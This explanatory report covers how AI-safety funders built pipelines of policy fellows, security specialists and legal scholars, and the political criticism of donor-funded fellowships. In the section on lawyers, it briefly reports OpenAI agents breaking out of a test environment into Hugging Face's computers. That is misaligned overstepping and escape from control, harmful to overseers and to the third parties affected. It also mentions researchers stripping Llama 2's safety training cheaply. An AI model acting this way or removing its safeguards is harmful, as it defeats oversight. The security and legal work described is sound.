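The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started in 2022, adopted the same model and became the main organisation using it. Open Philanthropy provided $2.9 million in initial funding. Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he used to advise technical people who wanted to enter policy but had very few programmes to recommend. He and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET.

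Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and complete paid work tests, according to Rise's job notice *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Those who succeed take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They learn how to write for policymakers and who the main players in Washington are, and they hear from people who have worked there for years. Fellows and possible hosts then interview each other. A placement goes ahead only if both sides agree, and Horizon funds it.

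The fellowship's advertised length and pay have changed. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing for the 2026 class, gave placements of 6 to 12 months and salaries of $113,000 for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows. The Rise notice for the same class allowed up to two years, which would be consistent with the listing if fellows can extend a shorter first term. For the class starting work in 2027, an advertisement from Rutgers offers one to two years of funding and between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. It invites senior candidates and requires no policy experience. The higher top salary makes the fellowship more realistic for someone in mid-career, although even $190,000 is modest compared with the pay at a leading AI company.

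Counts of Horizon's fellows differ mainly because they cover different groups and dates. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements in an evaluation probably written before 2025, since it quotes Antony Blinken as Secretary of State. According to the 2025 notice for the 2026 class, the community had more than 85 fellows and alumni. The Washington Examiner counted 15 fellows in congressional offices, which leaves out everyone in agencies and think tanks.

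People in Horizon's separate Career Accelerator don't belong in these figures because the program does not place them with a host. It gives them mentoring, introductions to employers and up to $100,000 each while they look for policy jobs or further study, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

Founders Pledge, which was recommending Horizon to donors, reported that every fellow so far had found a placement and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. It interviewed several fellows, who said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. These results are encouraging, but the first fellows had finished only recently, and Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers.

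### Three years of criticism

The first major attack came from the press. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were then preparing AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

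The critics in Bordelon's reporting feared that the fellows were drawing Congress's attention toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. By then Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

AI companies also had a route into the Senate. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) records that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, placed six AI fellows that year with the Senate Banking Committee and five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds. In December, Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relayed reports that five AI companies, including Microsoft and Google,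 supported the programme. Some offices therefore had help both from people paid by philanthropists worried about AI and from people paid partly by AI developers.

Critics disagreed about what the philanthropists wanted. In February 2024, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, accused EA think tanks of pushing the Biden administration into an arms race with China. Some of the policy experts VentureBeat interviewed were deeply uneasy about the billionaires' money and ideology, while others accepted that longer-term risks belonged in the debate.

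In July 2024 Cruz opened an investigation and wrote to four federal agencies to ask who was working for them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and what those people did. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, but by April 2024 they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, he named Moskovitz and argued that large AI companies were shaping policy from inside to keep out competitors.

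Cruz had a good point about records, because agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, so no central list shows who works where and who pays them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), other officials had raised the same concern before him, and technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through such assignments.

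Cruz widened the inquiry over the following months. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that in September 2024 he asked Matheny, by then head of the research organisation RAND, to explain RAND's role in drafting the executive order and to identify its staff and fellows who had worked with the government. Matheny had told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analysis had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. Cruz then asked the Justice Department to examine whether foreign groups working on American AI policy should have registered as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) cites his example, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit that had contacted federal lawmakers and officials.

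Under President Trump the criticism came from inside the White House. Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by EA-minded billionaires. Several defence officials also criticised effective altruism in September 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, who oversees the department's research, called the ideology dangerous. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

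*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) interprets these remarks as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it becomes law. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned loudly about AI the week before, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. If that reading is right, the officials were attacking the whole case for regulation, and placing fellows more carefully would not have satisfied them. Meanwhile, Horizon was advertising that its fellows had worked at the Department of War, among other places.

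Such pressure might lead a programme to close. A centre at New York University, backed by the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, paid for climate fellows in the offices of Democratic state attorneys general while those offices were suing oil companies. It closed in August 2026 as Congress examined its funding and operations, according to *Bloomberg-Backed Climate Group Paying Salaries of Democratic State AG Officials* (Catenacci, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Horizon is less exposed in one respect, because its fellows work for both parties. The Examiner found nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

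### Testing the charge

The critics allege that donors have gained hidden influence over AI policy and used it to crowd out other concerns. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that matter to their funders. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology and lets their hosts direct their work. It adds that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum.

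Fellows have worked on matters that many effective altruists care about. According to Horizon's profiles, a fellow with the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls, and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security studied how such controls might reduce risks from AI and biology. Both then received offers to stay in government. A Horizon fellow also worked in Banks's office while it was writing letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China, before Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act.

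It is much harder to show that the fellows changed anybody's policy. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped with the bill. Export controls have strong support among people who are concerned about China's military and have no interest in effective altruism. An office that already wanted tighter controls would naturally choose a fellow who knew about them. A better test would compare bills from offices that hosted fellows with bills from similar offices that did not, before and after the fellowships.

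There is some evidence that fellows are independent. Some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against heavy regulation. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism, although that person has a reason to say so. The stronger evidence is that hosts choose their fellows and direct their work. A donor still has influence, however, because it helps decide which experts are available free of charge.

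The first fellowship class gives limited support to the critics' claim that other concerns were being crowded out. Michael Yang went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on fairness in public technology. Krystal Jackson had worked on bias at the Census Bureau, and Julia Pan had researched AI ethics at Harvard. Their presence suggests that the funder did not exclude people who worked on present harms, but it does not show how the fellows in Congress divided their limited time between subjects.

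The complaint about secrecy is partly right. Horizon publishes the names of its fellows and where they worked, but its donors are harder to trace. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows that the two largest gifts in 2024, together worth $10.9 million, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts through which a person can give without being named in the recipient's tax filing. Outsiders therefore cannot check from these records whether Horizon's donors really span the political spectrum.

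Horizon also funds other fellowship organisations. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists grants of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $150,000 to AAAS, and $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists with members of Congress. A host who accepted a fellow from one of these groups might not know that some of the group's money came from Horizon's donors.

Critics also pointed to Moskovitz's investments. He was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Examiner itself acknowledged that ties to CSET do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often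 support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had followed every legal and ethical rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Borrowing outside experts is an old and common practice in American government, and Horizon's programme is small by comparison. In its 2025 budget request, the NSF alone asked for money to help support 1,630 borrowed positions, far more than the number of people Horizon had placed in total. A few well-placed staff can still have a large effect, as Buchanan's career suggests.

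### Other ways to supply the expertise

Britain has relied more on the state as employer. The government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay, so the institute can hire technical specialists as public employees and pay them more than an ordinary department could, without a donor covering the difference. The technology ministry also runs fellowships that encourage people in industry to spend a year in the public sector. These fellowships carry their own conflict of interest, because the fellows may well expect to return to their companies.

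American experts disagree more about who should pay to fix the present system than about whether it is weak. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly a good thing, particularly when fellows stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire itself. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves, a former advocate of its revival, thinks an equivalent would now cost nearly $100 million. That is a tiny share of the federal budget but about nine times Horizon's two largest gifts in 2024. Many voters already believe Congress has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

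Another option is to teach AI to people who already know government. Hammond's think tank runs a fellowship for mid-career conservative policy staff, and Hammond thinks the shortage of technical talent is greatest on the right. GovAI's fellows in Washington instead spend a summer on a supervised research project, which GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents as a way to build skills and contacts. Such research is useful preparation for a policy job, but it gives no practice in moving a bill through committee.

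### The demand for government evaluators

The government could soon need many more specialists to enforce new laws. In June 2026 Moran introduced a bill to make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he co-sponsored another that would require leading companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. Neither bill would achieve much unless someone in government could judge whether a report was complete or a shutdown switch worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows working on how government should evaluate advanced models and how to build the AI safety workforce.

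Agencies hired 150 people during the first six months of Biden's order, more than the 85 or so fellows and alumni that Horizon reported in 2025. A national programme of model testing would probably also need at least about 150 people, so fellowships could supply only part of the staff. Most evaluators would also need to know how to test models, which Horizon's ten weeks of policy training does not teach. Policy staff would still have to draft the rules, secure the budget and arrange access to the companies' systems.

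Many people who can do the testing have worked for the companies they would examine. In his letter, Cruz had already objected to the government's AI Safety Institute appointing Paul Christiano, who once led a language model alignment team at OpenAI, to a senior position. Cruz worried that officials with such ties might see confidential information from other AI companies. An evaluator paid by an outside donor would face the same suspicion, and Congress would have even more reason to ask about the funding.

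## From 2018: information security specialists

Information security specialists protect information from people who have no right to read or change it. Their everyday work includes controlling who sees a company's secrets, the problem Cruz raised about government evaluators. The AI safety field's largest funder began looking for such a specialist in 2018 and struggled to hire one, but a few years later AI companies were hiring dozens.

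### What security specialists know

A security specialist usually begins with a threat model, an account of who might attack an organisation, what those attackers can do and what they most want to take. The specialist then chooses defences, persuades staff to use them and audits them to check that they work.

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that hold its abilities, are among the things most worth stealing from an AI company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from Matheny's organisation, RAND, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who has a model's weights can run it for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words.

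A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Ladish (2024) recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that his group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

Security specialists are also useful because, unlike most engineers, they assume that an intelligent adversary is looking for a way to make a system fail. Some alignment researchers want more of this thinking in their own field, since a very capable AI system might find gaps that ordinary testing would miss. Others hope that cryptography could let rival companies or governments prove to each other how they use their computing power without revealing secrets.

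### The search that failed

Open Philanthropy began its search for a full-time security expert in February 2018. The expert would judge which protections were feasible for the organisations it funded, help to put them in place, and build up a field of security specialists concerned with catastrophic risk. Some of these organisations worked on biosecurity, where stolen notes could help someone make a weapon. In June 2019 two of the funder's staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, reported in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that the search had so far failed. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.)

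Candidates and senior people in the profession repeatedly described it as a "seller's market". A talented expert could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures and often involved running large teams on big, interesting projects. Working for a charitable funder would also do less for an expert's reputation than working for a large technology company. The duties were too varied to match a recognised title, such as security analyst or chief information security officer (CISO), which made the job look risky to cautious candidates.

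Open Philanthropy's staff knew little about the profession, so they found it hard to attract experts and to tell which ones were good. They were especially careful about whom they hired, because that person would probably see sensitive information and learn where other organisations were vulnerable. They also worried that groups dependent on their money would feel obliged to work with the new expert despite misgivings.

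None of these reasons is disbelief in AI risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser did find it hard to hire people with no prior interest in catastrophic risk, but they blamed the job market and the unusual nature of the work. A higher salary, a clearer job description or an adviser from the profession might have removed several of the obstacles. But this is the employer's account, and the experts who turned the job down might have given other reasons.

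Zabel and Muehlhauser instead proposed training people who already worried about catastrophic risk. Someone with a technical background could learn security in a top team at a company such as Google, or perhaps at an intelligence agency, then move to an organisation that needed protection. Such people would care less about prestige and think more about attacks by governments, which many companies don't try to resist. They could also become trusted advisers who helped the funder judge other candidates. Those who never found a job in the field would still have a well-paid profession.

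They expected the training to be very hard, had not looked closely at how to do it, and recommended the switch only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. In a reply, one reader reported applying for a six-month rotation in security engineering at Google because of the post.

The plan addressed motivation and trust, but it was slow, because a newcomer would need years to become the kind of senior expert Open Philanthropy had wanted in 2018.

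### From career advice to security levels

Interest grew slowly at first. In 2022, by Ladish's account, Anthropic's security team consisted of himself and Ben Mann, both part-time. That May, he and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, published a post on the EA Forum about problems that information security might help solve, such as protecting AI companies from government hackers. As of its last update that December, the EA Forum's *Information security* page listed only three recommendations: the 2019 post, the one by Ladish and Heim, and an interview from 80,000 Hours.

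In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added information security to its priority career paths. People at AI companies often told its advisers that security jobs were very important and hard to fill, according to its *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. Many of these employers also wanted staff who cared about preventing a catastrophe. The advice again stressed that the career carried little personal risk, since the US government expected jobs for security analysts to grow by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2031.

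Bloomfield, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to the career, argued that standard security advice serves profit and regulation, so someone who understands a charitable organisation's aims can protect it better. A reader on the EA Forum questioned whether security staff needed to share the organisation's mission, and asked why it could not just hire ordinary professionals and explain what it needed.

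The answer came as two anecdotes. In one, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors, who wrote policies telling staff not to "be the reason [company] loses a sale", although the company had clearly explained that sales were not the point. In the other, the security chief of a large technology company suggested that AI companies buy insurance against a breach. Insurance would compensate the company but not anyone harmed by a stolen model, and the security chief agreed once somebody pointed this out. Explaining the problem worked only in the second case. The reader concluded that a few people who could brief and manage contractors might be enough, which would mean training far fewer insiders.

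RAND's 2024 report gave the two communities a specific problem to work on together. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, 22 of them security experts: six from government, six from the wider industry, eight from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The other ten were senior staff at AI companies or independent experts who had worked at one. The people RAND thanked by name included Chris Inglis, formerly the US national cyber director, and the alignment researchers Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

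The researchers sorted attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the best-funded government operations. The experts estimated how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack was for each group, on a scale from 1 to 5, and met in workshops to discuss the scores. Each group has a matching security level. Level 2, for example, should stop most opportunistic criminals, and level 5 should stop a leading government determined to steal the weights. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it prevents scored above 1.

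Experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about government attackers, so the upper levels, which matter most for catastrophic risk, rest on the least certain estimates. The report still gave security staff, AI researchers and officials a common way to describe how well a company should protect a model.

The security trade publication SecurityWeek discussed the report with two of its researchers, Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav, who ran the security firm Pattern Labs. Chaver writes in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that the report became a voluntary industry standard and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew on it in their safety policies. RAND later extended the levels to "algorithmic insights", the ideas behind a model's design, which are harder to guard because people can pass them on in conversation.

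### Checking the 2019 forecast

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that in 2019 there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that it was at least "plausible" it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

The lower figure was reached early if security staff at frontier developers count. The 2019 post suggests they should, since Zabel and Muehlhauser described joining the security team of a leading AI project as a way to do a lot of good. By February 2024 Anthropic alone had "a few dozen" security staff and expected to double that number soon, according to Ladish, who had left the company in 2022.

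Most of these jobs would exist at any large technology company. OpenAI advertised for a *Global Detection and Response Lead* to manage "several small teams of senior engineers" who watch for attacks and respond to them, and for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* to work on risks from the company's own staff. Its vacancy for a *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* fits the 2019 wording more clearly, because the job is on a team that handles AI threats to global security that could become extremely severe.

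Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, the funder that ran the 2018 search under its old name, used a stricter test. Chaver counted about 120 people who had significantly advanced five security problems relevant to existential risk, such as protecting model weights and verifying how others use their chips. Their combined work was equivalent to that of 40 to 60 full-time people. Both figures are well above 25, but only the headcount exceeds 75.

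Chaver called the investigation "relatively shallow" and probably missed secret and independent work. Chaver's count of people also probably understates demand, the subject of the forecast, because demand includes unfilled jobs. McAleese's figure of 21 full-time equivalents is lower mainly because it covers only specialist organisations, while Chaver also included people at AI companies and policy institutes.

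Government staff are harder to count. Chaver lists the US Department of Homeland Security and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the groups that protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. An estimated 150 to 200 people contribute to that work, but Chaver considers it relatively well funded and leaves them out of the 120. Intelligence agencies also employ AI security specialists but don't publish how many.

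Specialist firms have added more jobs. Lahav's company, now called Irregular, tests AI models and sells security research. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* presents his work with RAND to potential customers, so it also helped establish the business.

AI may slow the growth in security jobs. In August 2025 The Information reported that a large IT company had cut half of its security incident response team after automating routine work. But at Anthropic, engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code the company adopts. Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that reviews and monitoring had to keep up. More code needs more checking, though people may do a shrinking share of that work.

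### What drew the profession in

Frontier developers hired their security leaders from industry. Jason Clinton became Anthropic's first CISO in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reports that OpenAI hired its CISO from the data company Palantir. Anthropic later recruited Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix to succeed Clinton, who stayed on as deputy. The Stack reported that Anthropic was "hiring widely across security".

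These employers could offer a recognised title, a large team and a famous project, which Open Philanthropy could not. Their success supports the view that the 2018 search failed mainly because of the job on offer. The new recruits may still have cared about catastrophic risk. Clinton, for example, promotes the security team's work to uphold Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

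The rules Anthropic described in October 2024 require stricter security for models that reach certain levels of capability. People worried about catastrophe had helped make such commitments normal, and the companies then needed specialists to meet them. This makes it hard to separate commercial demand for these specialists from the field's own influence.

In 2026, a well-known newsletter writer described the appeal of such a job in tl;dr sec's *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*. The writer recalled being happy at a software security company when an OpenAI recruiter called, but the offer seemed a "once in a lifetime" opportunity. Several future colleagues also spoke of a moral responsibility to secure the world's software as AI models improve. This appealed to a sense of mission that security specialists already understood, and it did not depend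 on any view about human extinction.

AI security became much more prominent in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and the company published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned over a year for misusing Claude in cyber operations. The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, says AI security has become one of the most sought-after skills in both fields because of Mythos and the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These events may have sped up hiring, but AI companies had already hired security specialists such as Clinton and Stuckey well before 2026.

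Most of the profession has still not taken up AI safety. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026), the Mileva founder puts the profession at about 5 million people and gives several reasons for this. Salespeople have promised security professionals revolutionary AI products for more than a decade, so many distrust any big claim about AI. They learn from security blogs, videos and conferences, and rarely visit LessWrong. Their employers pay them to prevent data breaches and ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money. Those who do worry about AI safety often cannot find a job that uses their skills without starting a new career.

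The same writer thinks the two communities often mean different things by "AI security". *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026) distinguishes protecting AI systems from manipulation, using AI to attack or defend other computers, and stopping foreign governments from stealing frontier models. In the writer's experience, AI safety people care mostly about theft. Security specialists who protect the AI systems that ordinary organisations already use have heard that their work is too short-term to count as AI safety. So some of the people the field wants to recruit already do related work that it does not value.

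Mileva teaches security teams about AI and advertises its course as help with compliance, risk management and careers. The lessons also cover catastrophic risk, including Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. The founder reports that participants finish the course alarmed and asking what they can do. That is encouraging, but the founder sells the course, and alarm at the end of a class is weak evidence that participants will change jobs.

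The argument for starting with compliance is stronger. A legal requirement gives an employer a reason to pay for training, and some of the people it trains may later work on larger risks. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven sets of American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Of the four approaches they considered for AI, they thought government-enforced standards were most likely to protect models from foreign governments. Such standards would require audits, inspections and government tests of companies' defences, all of which need security specialists. They would also cost industry the most.

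Recruiters in the field have moved away from the 2019 plan of training insiders. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* is a four-month remote programme in which experienced cybersecurity professionals work in small teams on research projects, with advice from AI security experts. It took applications until late December 2025. Chaver also lists mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers and national security among the people most needed. Open Philanthropy could not attract much the same group in 2018, and AI companies now offer them better pay.

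AI companies have good reasons to protect their property, but only up to a point. Ladish guessed in 2024 that most of them were between security levels 2 and 3, and that reaching level 5 might take about a third of a company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that did not, so he thought governments would have to help.

Companies have even less commercial reason to prepare for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Chaver estimated that 30 to 40 people had contributed to protecting weights and algorithms from theft, but only one to five had contributed to preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without permission. Chaver thinks people outside the AI safety community are very unlikely to take up that work.

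## From 2018: lawyers and legal scholars

When an AI system escapes its developer's control, lawyers are needed to help decide who pays for the damage. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) co-hosted an event about such failures, where a member of Congress gave the main speech. LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project, an idea from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, and much of the AI safety field's contact with the legal profession has been through LawAI.

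### What lawyers are trained to ask

Most safety rules tell people in advance what they must do, while liability law makes people pay for harm afterwards. The prospect of paying can also make companies more careful. An injured person usually has to show that the other side was careless. But for a few activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting, those responsible must pay for harm even if they were careful, which lawyers call strict liability. The Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023*, an advertisement for summer researchers, included among its suggested topics whether strict liability should cover developing and spreading transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

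The advertisement also suggested research on what US agencies can already do. For example, could an agency order safety tests of AI models under a statute that Congress passed before such models existed? The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine makes this doubtful, since it requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance.

In 2025 LawAI briefed congressional staff on a provision in a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. LawAI concluded that the provision raised significant problems under the Senate's Byrd Rule, which restricts what such a bill may contain. The Senate later removed the provision, but many people opposed it on other grounds, so it is hard to say how much the legal advice mattered.

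Governments often doubt that others will keep to their treaties. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes research by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi on whether a state could make its promises more credible by building AI agents that refuse to break a treaty. Someone would still have to decide what the treaty requires when its wording is unclear, as international lawyers routinely do.

An agent that obeys national law first needs a way to determine which country's law applies. An American company might run an agent on servers in Ireland for a customer in Brazil. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) lists several possible options, including the law of the place where the agent acts and the law of the developer's or user's country. Courts already have rules for choosing between countries' laws, known as conflict of laws, and Kolt and colleagues think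 these could be a useful starting point.

### From a student group to a research project

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came up in the Harvard group in autumn 2018, according to the project's launch post, *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project* (Schuett, 2020). By the launch, the project had received two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It had also held a seminar at Harvard Law School and formed a core team that the post called "mission-aligned", meaning its members shared the project's goals.

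The founders wanted to work out which problems legal scholars should study to do the most good, and then study them. Longtermism influenced their choice of four areas: advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. They considered opening a centre at a leading law school within two years, but the organisation is still independent.

The Legal Priorities Project reported in an overview of its programmes that 72 people applied for its first summer research fellowship in 2020 and six took part. The next year 148 applied and 15 took part. In 2022 the project spent about $1.1 million and had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers. That June it worked with the University of Hamburg to hold what it called the first conference on longtermism and the law, for about 30 people.

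### Asking law professors about future generations

The project's founders at first assumed that they would have to persuade other lawyers to care about people in the far future. Two of them, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, tested this with a survey of 516 legal academics at leading universities in English-speaking and common-law countries. Riley Harris, who summarised the survey for the EA Forum in 2023, reports that 88.6 per cent of the respondents were professors and 80.4 per cent were at least somewhat liberal.

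Martínez and Winter asked each person to rate, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protected the welfare of various groups and how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people in the near and far future, animals, the environment and AI. On average, respondents thought the law should protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. This gap was larger than for any other group, Martínez and Winter wrote in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), an article for Verfassungsblog, an academic forum on constitutional law.

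In the survey, 74.5 per cent of respondents also agreed that the law had some feasible and predictable way to influence the future at least 100 years from now. For the future at least 1,000 years from now, 40.9 per cent agreed, and fewer disagreed. Respondents were least confident that the law could help with AI. Only 56 per cent thought it could, compared with 84 per cent for climate change.

Another question concerned standing, the right to bring a case to court. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* reports that 68 per cent of respondents saw a reasonable legal basis for giving standing to people living up to 100 years from now, and 51 per cent for people living after that. No court had yet allowed future generations to sue.

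Martínez and Winter also surveyed more than 1,000 American adults and found similar wishes among liberals and conservatives. They concluded that legal longtermism, the view that the law should protect the far future, was close to common sense and even had a "democratic mandate". Advocates could therefore spend less effort on persuasion and more on drafting laws.

That conclusion is too strong. Respondents give up nothing by asking for more protection on a questionnaire, and they also wanted more for people alive today. They thought present people should have more protection than future ones, whereas many longtermists would give the two equal weight. About a third of the world's constitutions already mention future generations, but Harris notes that even strong provisions go unenforced. A reader of the article made the practical objection that legislators who cannot foresee events cannot define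 what would violate a duty to the future. Such laws then tend to become statements of good intentions.

The survey is good evidence that many law professors felt some sympathy for future people, but not direct evidence that they would join a longtermist organisation or make AI risk their subject.

### Who got into the summer institute

In September 2022 the project held a one-week summer institute in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. It wanted to reach an audience with less previous exposure to its ideas, and it did attract one. Of 473 applicants, 402 had little or no exposure to longtermism. Yet these newcomers filled only 14 of the 35 places, while the other 71 applicants filled 21:

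| Previous exposure to longtermism | Applicants | Places | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 402 | 14 | 3.5% |
| More | 71 | 21 | 29.6% |

Applicants who already knew the ideas were about eight and a half times as likely as newcomers to get a place. If the organisers had given out places in proportion to applications, newcomers would have received about 30.

The figures don't show that the organisers favoured their own circle. Someone who has read about existential risk probably cares about it more and can better explain why a week on the subject would be useful. The two groups may also have differed in age and training. Nearly half of all applicants were undergraduates, and if most of these were newcomers, part of the gap could reflect a preference for people further along in their studies. A fair test would compare applicants with similar records and reasons for applying.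 Still, it is odd for an introductory course to favour people with previous knowledge, since they stand to learn the least.

Hiring provides clearer evidence. The Legal Priorities Project's annual report for 2022 records 79 applications for one visiting and three permanent senior research posts. The applicants included three full professors, seven associate professors and 28 assistant professors. The project made one offer, to Maas, who had been one of its summer fellows the year before. It said its main bottleneck was the shortage of senior researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk. Many highly qualified applicants were new to these ideas, it said, which limited what it could offer them.

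Open Philanthropy had struggled to attract a single information security expert, whereas the legal project had 38 professors asking for work. It could have taught some of them about existential risk, though with so few researchers it may not have had the time. It may also have had other reasons for turning people down, but by its own account, familiarity with the field's ideas mattered a great deal.

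A writing competition the same year drew in outsiders more easily. Entrants competed for prizes of up to $30,000 by writing about how the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for new rules could take account of catastrophic risks. A former summer fellow won first prize, and Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, established scholars of environmental law and regulation, won second prizes. They could answer a question from their own discipline without adopting any view of the far future.

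### How the advertisements changed

The project presented its 2022 institute as an introduction for "altruistically-minded" students and young professionals to issues affecting the long-term future. The programme included talks on catastrophic climate change and on using lawsuits to reduce biological risks, and a career workshop with an 80,000 Hours adviser.

Four years later, LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* invited American lawyers, law students and academics with "an interest in AI law and policy". It aimed to give them the knowledge and contacts to help make advances in AI "beneficial and safe for everyone". About 90 people were expected, and the topics included liability, insurance and the regulation of computing power. The invitation did not mention altruism or the long-term future. LawAI now describes its mission as promoting security, welfare and the rule of law.

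The project's language changed in stages. In the summer of 2023 it was still recruiting fellows to study how the law could reduce existential risks from AI, and it asked applicants how familiar they were with the debate on the subject. It appears to have taken its present name between late November 2023 and early February 2024, based on the posts listed on the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* page. LawAI's first fellowship advertisement under that name, in February 2024, referred to risks from transformative AI.

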